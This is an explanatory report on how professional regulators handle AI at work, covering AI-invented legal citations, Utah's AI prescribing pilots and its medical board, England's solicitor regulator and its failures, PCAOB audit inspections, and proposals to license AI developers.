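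Better models also did not reduce the count in earlier years. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that were fake fell from about 25 percent with the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.2 percent with the best model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.6 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The number of fake citations in court kept rising throughout this period. Current models are newer than those tested, so the results can't rule out Charlotin's explanation for 2026.

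Even a low error rate adds up over a whole document. Suppose a brief contains 15 citations and each has the same independent chance of being fake. If that chance is 1.2 percent, the chance of at least one fake is about 17 percent (1 − 0.988¹⁵). At 6.6 percent, it is about 64 percent. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models produce more citations per document and cite more obscure cases, which take longer to check.

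The penalties are small compared with the cost of checking a brief. Of the listed American lawyers, 27 percent had to pay something, and the median payment was $3,000, which works out to about $800 per lawyer caught. The true average is higher because a few awards are very large, but $800 is less than the $1,500 that checking a brief cost in the earlier illustration. Lawyers probably worry more about their reputations. In Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*, Charlotin says that such a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters", even though some still win on the merits.

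Making briefs easier to check may therefore help more than raising fines. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents to find them. The agent that caught the most errors, which ran on GPT-5, found 84 percent of them, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, found only 63 percent of the errors, but about three in four of its flags were correct. Most of the agents found more than 80 percent of the citations to nonexistent cases. Neither leading agent could replace a careful lawyer, but a lawyer with ten minutes to spare could run one and look up whatever it flagged.

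Sanctions may still have kept lawyers from filing many more invented cases, but nobody has tested this by comparing similar courts with harsh and lenient judges. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," and his list is tiny compared with the number of documents that lawyers file.

### The mistakes that no judge sees

Invented cases are the easiest AI errors to catch, and they may be giving way to harder ones. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. Searching for the case name will not expose these errors because the case exists, so someone has to read it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) identifies another kind of error, arguments that subtly hurt the client, which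 an opponent has no reason to point out.

A lawyer's brief goes to an opponent and a judge, but there may be nobody to check the advice a lawyer gives in private, which can come from the same AI tool. If the tool gives a wrong answer about whether a client can break a lease, the lawyer may pass it on, and the client will act on it. Williams cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions, though the tools have probably improved since then.

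Mistakes in contracts can go unnoticed for even longer. If an AI system drafts a clause that fails to limit a client's liability, the error may not matter until a dispute arises years later, and most contracts never lead to one. If one does, the client may not know that AI helped draft the clause. A court interpreting the clause would have little reason to ask, so the case would probably never appear on Charlotin's list.

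Leaked confidences are even harder to trace. Ham considers many of the warnings about them overblown. He says most AI models train on a user's data only if the user agrees, and a lawyer can check the terms as with any cloud storage. However, i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover conversations with a chatbot. Someone who describes the weak points of their case to a chatbot could therefore be creating evidence for the other side, even if the chatbot never trains on what they typed.

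To find errors like these, a regulator would have to inspect a sample of lawyers' files without waiting for a complaint. Inspectors would be reading confidential documents, so clients would need strong safeguards. Lawyers would probably have to fund the inspections.

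## Have medical boards governed doctors' use of AI?

Medical boards have told doctors that they remain responsible for decisions they make with AI, but boards have had little control over AI systems that make decisions themselves. When Utah began letting an AI system renew prescriptions in January 2026, the state's medical board found out only after the launch. As in law, guidance in medicine came early and deals mainly with AI that a professional supervises.

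### Who sits on a medical board

A state medical board licenses doctors and helps decide what happens to those who break the rules. Some states have a second board for osteopathic doctors, who hold a different medical degree. The boards' national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), has 70 member boards (FSMB, 2024).

Utah's medical board has nine doctors, three physician assistants and two members of the public, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June. Licence holders therefore have 12 of the 14 seats, and they dominate other licensing boards too. The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for May record its ordinary work. Members interviewed people on probation, approved the colleagues who would supervise them, and supported suspending a doctor who had missed reports and failed an audit of continuing education.

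Formally, the board only advises the Division of Professional Licensing, the state agency that enforces Utah's licensing laws. Some other states' boards can impose penalties themselves.

### How often boards discipline doctors

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, ranks boards by how many serious disciplinary actions they take each year per 1,000 licensed doctors. The Los Angeles Times' *California lags behind most states in disciplining doctors, report finds* described an earlier ranking, which counted revocations, surrenders, suspensions, probation and restrictions as serious.

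Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* again found large differences between states. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How well is the public protected from bad doctors?* reports that rates ranged from 1.82 in Ohio to 0.17 in Indiana, and that the national rate dipped. Wisconsin had a rate of 1.49 and Georgia 0.24. The ranking leaves out ten boards that license fewer than 5,000 doctors each.

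Bars seem to be somewhat stricter than medical boards. In 2018 they suspended, disbarred or put on probation between 1.5 and 1.9 of every 1,000 active lawyers, depending on how many received more than one penalty. Only the few strictest medical boards reach that rate. The comparison is rough because the years and definitions differ, and doctors with licences in several states make each board's rate look lower.

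Ohio's rate is nearly 11 times Indiana's, a slightly wider gap than the one between the strictest and most lenient bars. The gap between states seems to persist. In the 2019–2021 ranking, which shares one year of data with the later one, Ohio was again near the top and Georgia and Indiana near the bottom. Robert Oshel, who helped write that edition, told The Hospitalist that nothing suggests doctors are worse in some states than in others. He blamed the differences on uneven enforcement, small budgets and boards dominated by doctors.

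Longer-term changes in discipline are harder to determine. The Los Angeles Times reported a national rate of 3.05 per 1,000 for 2009, down from a peak of 3.72 in 2004. Those figures came from the Federation, but the newer rankings use a federal data bank, so the two series may not measure the same things.

### What the Federation tells doctors about AI

*Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), which the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted in April 2024, holds doctors accountable for how they use AI and for the results. The FSMB adopted it about 17 months after ChatGPT's release and three months before the American Bar Association issued its opinion on AI. According to a law firm's summary, Akin's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024), doctors should use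 AI only to supplement their own judgement. The FSMB also wants boards to require doctors to be proficient with AI, and advises against letting chatbots replace human contact with patients.

Law360 reports that doctors remain responsible for their use of AI even if a hospital or another employer supplies it. The same guidance cites a prediction that AI will replace up to 80 percent of doctors' current tasks. If that happens, doctors will be responsible for much work they did not do.

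The Federation cannot discipline anyone, so its policy has force only if a state acts on it. The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025) cites the Federation and lists possible penalties for misuse, from a letter of concern to the loss of a licence. But the board decides case by case what use is appropriate. It would presumably still have to show that a doctor broke the state's existing Medical Practice Act. Like the bar's guidance, the policy mostly warns professionals about duties they already had.

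### Why a misdiagnosis is harder to prove than a fake citation

It is unclear whether any medical board has disciplined a doctor for relying on AI. Public Citizen's rates would not reveal it, because they measure how often doctors are penalized, not what tools they used. Even the record of a case about a missed diagnosis might not mention AI if nobody asked whether the doctor had used it.

The opposing side can look up a fake citation in a public court file, but a wrong diagnosis is usually recorded only in a confidential medical record. The patient may not learn of it for years. A bad outcome also doesn't prove the doctor was careless, since some patients get worse under excellent care.

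The harm may also be visible only when the results of many patients are compared. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and ten of them have cancer. A careful doctor misses two of the ten, while a doctor who trusts the software too readily misses three. Someone could die because of the extra mistake, but each of the three files would show an error that careful doctors also make. A board that investigates one complaint at a time is therefore unlikely to notice the difference.

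### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's prescribing pilots collect results from many decisions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily relax rules for companies that want to test AI. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has to work with the agency that regulates the industry to do so. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

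The first of these pilots involved Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for certain chronic conditions but is not allowed to write new ones or prescribe controlled substances. Legion's pilot also covers renewals, and its AI must pass the patient to a human if it detects warning signs such as suicidality or mania.

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health went further in October 2026 with an AI that issues first prescriptions for acne, for a fee starting at $4.99 a month. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the pilot excludes severe acne.

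Doctors check less as each pilot goes on.

| Pilot | Before the prescription goes out | After it goes out | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Every renewal in phase one | Review soon afterwards in phase two | Random samples |
| Legion | First 250 requests; over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests; over 99% agreement | Monthly random samples |
| Nolla | First 100 patients; 95% agreement | Up to 500 patients; 95% agreement | Monthly 10% sample, plus side effects and escalated cases |

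The details about Legion come from the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Those about Nolla come from a company post quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Nolla says two doctors approve each prescription in the first stage of its pilot, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions only one. That article also describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

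Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval to move to the next stage. The agreement target does not look demanding, since Nolla already reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases. A lower target than Legion's is reasonable for acne creams, which are less dangerous than many other drugs.

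Meeting the safety target would also leave the rate of serious events uncertain. If 600 patients went through the first two stages without a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200 (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That uncertainty would matter more for riskier drugs. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company is exploring birth control (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

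The final stage relies on sampling. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 1 percent were seriously wrong, a 10 percent sample would include on average one of the ten bad ones. Reports of side effects might expose others. Sampling could reveal a recurring fault after a few months, but it would not protect most patients who received a bad prescription in the meantime. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) raises the related objection that staged pilots make human review occasional.

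Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure too, because doctors disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reported early results in which reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as with each other. That is encouraging, though an AI system and a doctor can make the same mistake.

### What part did Utah's medical board play?

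The board had no part in approving the Doctronic pilot. In a letter of April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board pointed out that a prescription renewal is also a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that patients who skip this check may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

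The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that doctors were still approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order in July, and that none of the five specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

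A board made up mostly of doctors and physician assistants has an obvious interest in reserving prescribing for licensed people. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. Neither public member did, but both attended the May meeting at which the board ratified it unanimously. Groups without a professional stake have also objected. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), which 11 organisations signed, asked the Federation to press boards to oppose AI renewals until someone had reviewed their legality and safety.

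After the dispute, the state involved the board more. The AI office asked it to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, and in June the board discussed whether it had the authority to propose a working group. By September, the Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) included an "AI Working Group Update". Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, told KSL that board members were included in developing Nolla's pilot.

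The board was consulted, but this did not give it a veto. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lists the AI office, the licensing division, the company and its subsidiary as parties to the Nolla deal, but not the board.

In June, the Federation's representative told Utah's board that Federation guidance treated AI as a tool to assist a clinician and did not cover autonomous use. The Federation had not announced a group to draft recommendations on autonomous systems until May, four months after Utah's first agreement (FSMB, 2026).

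### Who else governs medical AI?

Several other bodies can act on medical AI, often where a medical board cannot. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device and can require a review before that software is sold. Utah can waive only its own laws, not federal requirements. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a device and, if so, whether the company had the FDA's permission.

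Hospitals choose which tools their doctors use, and they already check the doctors' records. Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2019-2021* notes that hospitals must search a national data bank of disciplinary and malpractice records when they appoint a doctor, and again for all their medical staff at least every two years. Patients cannot see individual doctors' records there. The data bank was not designed to warn hospitals about bad software.

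Insurers can influence AI through what they pay for and what risks they cover. Utah asks companies for their insurance policy before it signs an agreement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

Courts can award damages after a patient has been hurt. Nolla's agreement forbids the company to disclaim liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. It also leaves injured users free to sue under any law the state has not waived. Patients can therefore seek damages even if no doctor broke a rule, but they still have to discover the harm and prove what caused it.

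### When a doctor did not choose the tool or make the decision

If a hospital buys software that misses a certain kind of tumour and a doctor follows its advice, the doctor is responsible under the Federation's policy. This rule makes sense because a doctor who could blame the software would have less reason to check it. A board can fairly punish a doctor who ignored obvious symptoms because the software reported nothing wrong.

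A doctor who uses faulty AI software may have had no say in buying it and no access to its test results. Suspending that doctor would leave every colleague using the same software. The hospital could withdraw it or the developer could fix it, but neither needs a medical licence. Disciplining a licensed medical director who approved the software despite poor test results would do more good, though a medical board would first have to establish who made that choice.

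When an AI system prescribes without a doctor's review, the medical board may have nobody to discipline. Licensed doctors oversee Nolla's pilot, but in its final stage most prescriptions will go out without their review. The state can respond to a fault by changing the product. After concerns about Doctronic, for example, one drug was removed from the list of drugs its AI may renew, and the change applied to every patient at once.

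One model that Utah's AI office has presented would treat AI somewhat like a new doctor, with an FDA evaluation, a supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. Parts of the profession oppose giving AI anything close to a licence. Washington's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a medical licence, according to the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). A resolution proposed to the American Medical Association would have it draft model legislation to stop the Federation from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

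Utah's latest draft law would put more responsibility on companies. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the proposal, which the state's AI office published on November 24 for the 2027 legislative session. It divides AI systems into those that wait for a clinician's decision, those that act first under an approved protocol, and those that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. A company would be held responsible as a provider, with no protection from malpractice claims. The office calls the draft "not set in stone" and is asking for comments.

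## Does outside regulation of professions work better?

Taking away a profession's power to police itself has not always improved oversight. England and Wales gave solicitors an independent regulator, but the share of solicitors who receive serious penalties is about as small as the share of lawyers who do in California, and the regulator failed to prevent two large losses of clients' money. American auditing is more encouraging. Since 2003, outside inspectors have checked auditors' work without waiting for complaints, although political pressure now threatens that system.

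### Splitting the Law Society's roles

Until the 2000s the Law Society of England and Wales both represented and disciplined solicitors, the lawyers who mostly advise clients and prepare cases. In 2003 the government asked David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the arrangement. He considered taking regulation away from the professional bodies, but in December 2004 he recommended that they keep it, separate it from their work for members, and answer to a new oversight board. Parliament largely followed his advice in the Legal Services Act 2007, which also let non-lawyers own law firms.

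| Body | What it does | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) | Licenses solicitors and law firms, writes their rules, investigates and fines them | Board with a lay majority |
| Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal | Hears the most serious cases and can strike a solicitor off | Panels, usually of two solicitors and one layperson |
| Legal Ombudsman | Handles complaints about poor service | Board with a lay majority |
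| Legal Services Board | Oversees the SRA and the other legal regulators | Board with a lay chair and majority |

Solicitors have kept more influence over their regulation than the word "independent" suggests. They usually fill two of the three seats on the panels that can end a solicitor's career, the same balance as on a Massachusetts hearing panel. Their fees also fund the SRA.

The Legal Ombudsman is probably the clearest gain for ordinary clients. American bars dismiss many complaints because poor service often isn't misconduct. An English client whose solicitor never returns calls can instead go to the Ombudsman, which can order compensation of up to £50,000 without deciding whether the solicitor deserves discipline. But the Ombudsman has struggled with backlogs.

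### Is the English regulator stricter?

*SRA: Tribunal shortcomings and record reports about solicitors* (Rose, 2026) gives England's figures for the year to October 2025, which look much like those of an American bar.

| England and Wales, year to October 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports of concerns about solicitors | 15,914 |
| Matters referred for investigation | 2,673 |
| Fines issued by the SRA | 176 |
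| Tribunal cases concluded | 107 |
| Tribunal cases that ended with no order | 12 |

The other 95 tribunal cases are equal to 0.05 percent of the number of practising solicitors, which is 176,972. California disciplined 0.06 percent of its lawyers in fiscal year 2025. Adding the SRA's fines raises the English figure to about 0.15 percent, above Washington's 0.11 percent, but the SRA imposed some of those fines on firms, and a case can involve several solicitors.

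The SRA seems quicker than California. It aims to finish 93 percent of investigations within 12 months, and it met that target in 11 months of the year. It also cut cases open for more than two years from 161 to 60 between October 2023 and October 2025. It issued nearly twice as many fines as the year before, while discipline in California fell by a third. But a regulator can also be quick because it closes cases too readily, and the SRA closed 1,777 investigations with no further action.

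Without comparable figures from before the 2007 Act, it is unclear whether the reform made discipline stricter. The SRA may soon rely less on formal cases. Legal Futures' *SRA to explore "alternative regulatory tools" to investigations* (2026) links this to a plan to tackle risks earlier. Earlier action could prevent harm, but California's diversion programme shows that regulators can also use informal outcomes to save money.

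### Axiom Ince

The SRA's best-known failure involved Axiom Ince, a law firm that grew quickly by buying others. The SRA closed it in October 2023. About £60 million of clients' money was missing, and roughly 1,400 people lost their jobs, according to the Legal Services Board's *Enforcement action begun against SRA following Axiom Ince review*.

The Berkeley Partnership's *LSB Section 32 Directions* (2026), a consultancy's review of the SRA's reforms, reports that the SRA had intelligence about a rapid series of acquisitions from September 2020 but did not assess the risk until March 2023. SRA staff inspected the firm in October 2022 but missed a chance to find the gap because they did not compare the client account balances with bank statements or ask the bank to confirm them.

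The Legal Services Board hired Carson McDowell, a Northern Irish law firm that the SRA does not regulate, to investigate. In October 2024 the firm concluded that the SRA had not acted "adequately, effectively and efficiently" and had not taken all the steps it could or should have. The SRA admitted some errors but disputed the findings, as Rose describes in *The SRA – an unprecedented crisis of confidence*.

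In May 2025 the board issued binding directions to the SRA, the first time it had used that power. The directions covered governance, risk and the supervision of firms, including how the SRA protects client money and monitors mergers. A year later The Berkeley Partnership judged that the SRA had completed 48 of the 60 steps in its action plan. Five were partly complete, and seven were not yet due or needed outside approval. The reviewers could not yet confirm that the new procedures worked in practice.

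By then another group of firms had collapsed. In February 2026 the SRA closed 11 of the 12 connected practices known as PM Law. Jenner & Block's *Serious Event Review* (2026), which the SRA commissioned from an outside law firm, found that the SRA had missed several chances to act:

- In November 2024 a manager raised serious concerns about the main firm. A colleague on the forensic team chose a routine review instead of an urgent investigation, which delayed action by more than four months.
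- The investigator who visited in 2025 did not know that colleagues had investigated part of the group in 2023.
- That investigator confirmed the account balances with the bank but did not study the statements, which showed £2 million passing through three of the firm's accounts on a single day. The investigation ended with a finding of "no concerns".
- In September 2025 staff asked for an urgent investigation of a related firm. Nobody was assigned to it until January 30, 2026, days before the group collapsed.

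One of the SRA's main reforms after Axiom Ince was to confirm balances with the bank. This fixed the gap in the 2022 inspection, but PM Law's accounts needed a different check. A regulator will probably keep missing new kinds of fraud if it only fixes its most recent mistake.

The SRA failed in much the same way as the State Bar of California did with Thomas Girardi, by treating many reports about the same people as separate problems. But the State Bar's staff had taken money and favours from Girardi, whereas Jenner & Block blamed the SRA's failure mainly on its computer systems, training and stretched staff. Changing who controls a regulator may remove the temptation to protect a friend, but staff would still need to connect separate reports about the same firm.

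England had stronger oversight than California because the Legal Services Board could order changes, while California's auditor could only recommend them. But the board was slow, issuing its directions almost 20 months after Axiom Ince's closure. It also cannot choose the SRA's board members, though it criticised their leadership after PM Law. Legal Futures' *Oversight regulator steps up pressure on SRA in wake of PM Law* puts the client money lost at the two groups at about £100 million in total. The Legal Services Board is now setting more targets, and solicitors and firms will pay an extra £25 million for reform.

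### Fake citations in English courts

England's independent legal regulators were not noticeably faster than California to issue their first guidance on AI. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, published a blog post on ChatGPT in October 2023. The SRA warned about material invented by AI that November, the same month that California's guidance appeared.

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases in which lawyers had filed false material. In one, a claim for a homeless man, the barrister Sarah Forey had misstated housing law and cited cases that did not exist. In the other, the solicitor Abid Hussain had relied on his client's legal research without checking it. The court held that lawyers must check research against authoritative sources, whether it comes from AI or another person.

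The judges noted that there was already "no shortage of professional guidance". They told regulators and the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure lawyers followed it. In future cases, the court would ask whether those leaders had done so.

English judges seem more willing than American ones to refer lawyers to their regulator. The High Court said a referral would probably be appropriate whenever a lawyer filed false citations, and that public criticism alone would rarely be enough. Only about a fifth of the American lawyers on Charlotin's list seem to have been referred.

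The court penalties in *Ayinde* were modest. According to the International Bar Association's *Technology*, Forey and the claimant's legal representatives each had to pay £2,000 towards the other side's costs, and the court did not start contempt proceedings. It referred Forey to the Bar Standards Board and the solicitor in her case to the SRA. Hussain had reported himself to the SRA. Neither regulator seems to have announced a penalty for Forey or Hussain in the 18 months since the ruling, although an investigation can continue or end without publicity.

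Referrals to regulators have continued. Legal Futures' *Barrister referred to BSB for misleading tribunal with ChatGPT* describes an immigration barrister, Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman, who cited a fake case and then tried to hide where it came from. The tribunal referred him to his regulator but not to the police, because he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases.

The first false citations to reach the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal came from Abishek Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered in England who was defending himself before it. He faced charges over a criminal conviction for employing someone who had no right to work. According to the Law Society Gazette, his written defence contained AI-generated citations, and so did the email he sent to explain them. The charges quoted by the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) date that email to April 9, 2026, and the tribunal had struck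 him off by September. The tribunal acted quickly, but it had received the false citations itself, and it said that the conviction alone would have ended his registration. The case is therefore weak evidence of how England will treat a solicitor who makes a careless mistake for a client.

### A slower but more useful penalty in Victoria

A case in the Australian state of Victoria gives a cleaner measure of how quickly an independent regulator acts. A solicitor whom the court called "Mr Dayal" gave a judge an AI-generated list of authorities with inaccurate citations and summaries. Solicitor News' *Australia’s first lawyer sanctioned over AI false case list in court* (2025) dates the hearing to July 19, 2024. The state's regulator restricted his practising certificate 13 months later, on August 19, 2025.

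Lawyers' own regulators took about as long to deal with citations of AI-invented cases, from just under 12 months in Colorado to about 18 in Ohio. There are too few examples to rank the systems, but they give no sign that independent regulators act faster.

The penalty was better designed than most. According to the Victorian Legal Services Board's *Statement on the ‘Mr Dayal’ matter* (2025), the lawyer can no longer run his own practice or handle clients' money. He must work as an employee under supervision for two years, and both he and his supervisor must report to the regulator every quarter. An American suspension, by contrast, usually stops a lawyer from working for a while and then lets them return to the same habits, often in solo practice, as Rozema found.

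### Licensing an AI law firm

The SRA licenses firms as well as people, so it could examine a law firm built around AI before the firm took any clients. In May 2025 it announced that it had authorised Garfield, which uses AI to help small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The SRA said it had checked how the firm would protect confidential information and guard against invented material. Garfield's system cannot propose case law, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for its work, and the firm must carry insurance.

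Those limits deal directly with the best-known risk, invented cases, because the system never suggests case law. It can still get the facts of a debt wrong. Authorisation also shows only that the SRA accepted the firm's plans, and Axiom Ince had a licence too. But compared with the American dispute over whether ChatGPT practises law, England at least has a way to approve a system with conditions and withdraw permission later.

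### How auditors lost the power to police themselves

Listed companies must have an outside accounting firm audit their financial statements. Because the company pays the auditor, an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason not to challenge it. Auditors hired by AI companies would face the same conflict of interest.

Before 2002, American audit firms policed themselves through peer review. Every three years, each firm had its quality controls examined by another firm, under a programme run by the profession's main association and overseen by a board that the profession funded. A firm that criticised a rival harshly could expect the same treatment when its own turn came. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the time that Enron, an energy company Andersen audited, collapsed in an accounting scandal in December 2001.

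After a second huge accounting fraud, at the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers firms that audit listed companies, inspects them and can fine them or revoke their registration. Only two of the board's five members may be accountants. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appoints the members and approves the budget.

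Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* reports that listed companies will pay the PCAOB $280.3 million for 2026 and brokers and dealers another $25.7 million. The money does not come from auditors, so their fees do not rise when the board hires more inspectors.

### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose a sample of audits, many because they look risky, then read the files and question the auditors. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it. It can also ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. Criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls stay confidential if the firm fixes them within a year, much as some disciplinary measures against lawyers do.

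The most serious inspection finding is that an audit firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be correct. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), inspectors found such deficiencies in 26 percent of the audits they checked at the four dominant firms in both 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025.

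A professional body that waits for complaints would miss most cases in which an auditor skipped a test, because investors rarely see the auditor's files. They can't know about the skipped test unless the company later fails or corrects its accounts.

It is harder to show that inspections improved audits, because the 2002 law also stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit and moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of directors. Any of these changes could explain an improvement. In a 2016 study, the accountancy researcher Phillip Lamoreaux separated out the effect of inspection by looking at foreign companies listed in the United States. Their auditors all worked under American rules, but some governments had refused to let the PCAOB's inspectors in, so he could compare auditors who faced inspection with those who did not. Auditors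 open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that barred inspectors may differ in other ways, but this is better evidence for inspection than anything available on lawyers.

### An inspector under pressure

The fall to 8 percent in 2025 may not be a real improvement. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025. Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the overall fall between 2024 and 2025 at 1 in 14,000. A change in which audits the inspectors chose could still explain it.

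He suspects that the PCAOB or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, though he calls this speculation. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's improvement but nothing similar for this one. The four reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. The PCAOB's new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, and it is not known whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm. None of this is strong evidence, and new board members could account for some of the delay. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit industry's association, the Center for Audit Quality, describes the results as meaningful progress by the firms.

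The pressure on the PCAOB is easier to document. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, and JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that those removed included a former SEC commissioner. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is 9.4 percent smaller than the 2025 budget, and the chair's pay fell by about half. Canadian Accountant, citing the Financial Times, reports that the PCAOB had about 500 inspection staff in December 2025 and expected to cut that number substantially.

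The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* argues that if rising deficiency rates once justified more money, falling rates should justify less. This creates a bad incentive, because a regulator that inspects less or overlooks more will report fewer deficiencies, which then become the argument for another cut. The rate can guide the budget only if someone independent checks that inspections are as thorough as before.

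### Which changes made the difference?

Proactive inspection has the best evidence behind it. Besides the audit results, the SRA checked more than 2,000 law firms for compliance with its rules on publishing prices and other information, and by October 2025 it had issued 838 warnings and 55 fixed penalties. At most 45 percent of the firms checked received one or the other. Few clients would have complained about a missing price list. But an inspection is useful only if the inspector looks at the right records and understands them. A client account is much harder to check than a website, and the SRA inspected both Axiom Ince and PM Law without finding the missing money.

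Lay control has a weaker record. It should make favouritism less likely, and it gave the PCAOB a majority with no background in accounting. But the SRA had a lay majority during both of its failures, and Jenner & Block found that nobody on the SRA's board knew about the risks at PM Law until February 2026. Lay members can't overrule lenient decisions they don't know about. Taking control away from a profession can also give it to politicians, as the changes at the PCAOB show.

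The amount a regulator spends on enforcement explains little by itself. The SRA spent £28.5 million on investigations and enforcement, or about £160 per practising solicitor. California spends more than $400 per lawyer and does not discipline a larger share of them. Who pays may matter more. Lawyers in both places pay for their own enforcement. Auditors do not pay the PCAOB, so they have less reason to object when it expands, though it still depends on the SEC for its budget.

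Authority over firms is probably the most useful power to give regulators for governing AI at work. A firm chooses the AI tool, sets the deadline and decides whether a second person checks the result, but most American bars can discipline only the lawyer who signed the brief. A regulator with this authority could ask a firm for 50 pieces of AI-assisted advice, check them against the law, and order the firm to change its procedures if too many were wrong. These checks would also cover work that never reaches a court.

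## How would a licensed profession of AI developers work?

Under a licensing system for AI developers, only licensed people could build certain AI systems for sale, and a board could take away the licence of anyone who worked carelessly. The existing proposals differ mainly over who would need the licence. The closest precedent, the licensing of software engineers in Texas, attracted very few people, partly because hardly anyone was required to have a licence. The most workable version would have one licensed person approve each system, but that approval gives less assurance as AI writes more of the code and the person can check only a small part of it.

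### Sharma's plan, step by step

The fullest proposal comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, who outlined it in an essay, *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), and developed it in a law review article (Sharma, 2025). She blames much of the harm from AI on bad engineering. For example, developers rushed out hundreds of tools in 2020 to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its spread, some of them within four weeks. Researchers who reviewed the tools found basic errors in how they had been trained or tested. They judged none of them ready for use on patients, but some were already in use.

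The first step in her plan is a law requiring a licence to build commercial AI. She leaves open whether states or Congress should pass it, but she favours a single federal board because AI products cross state lines easily.

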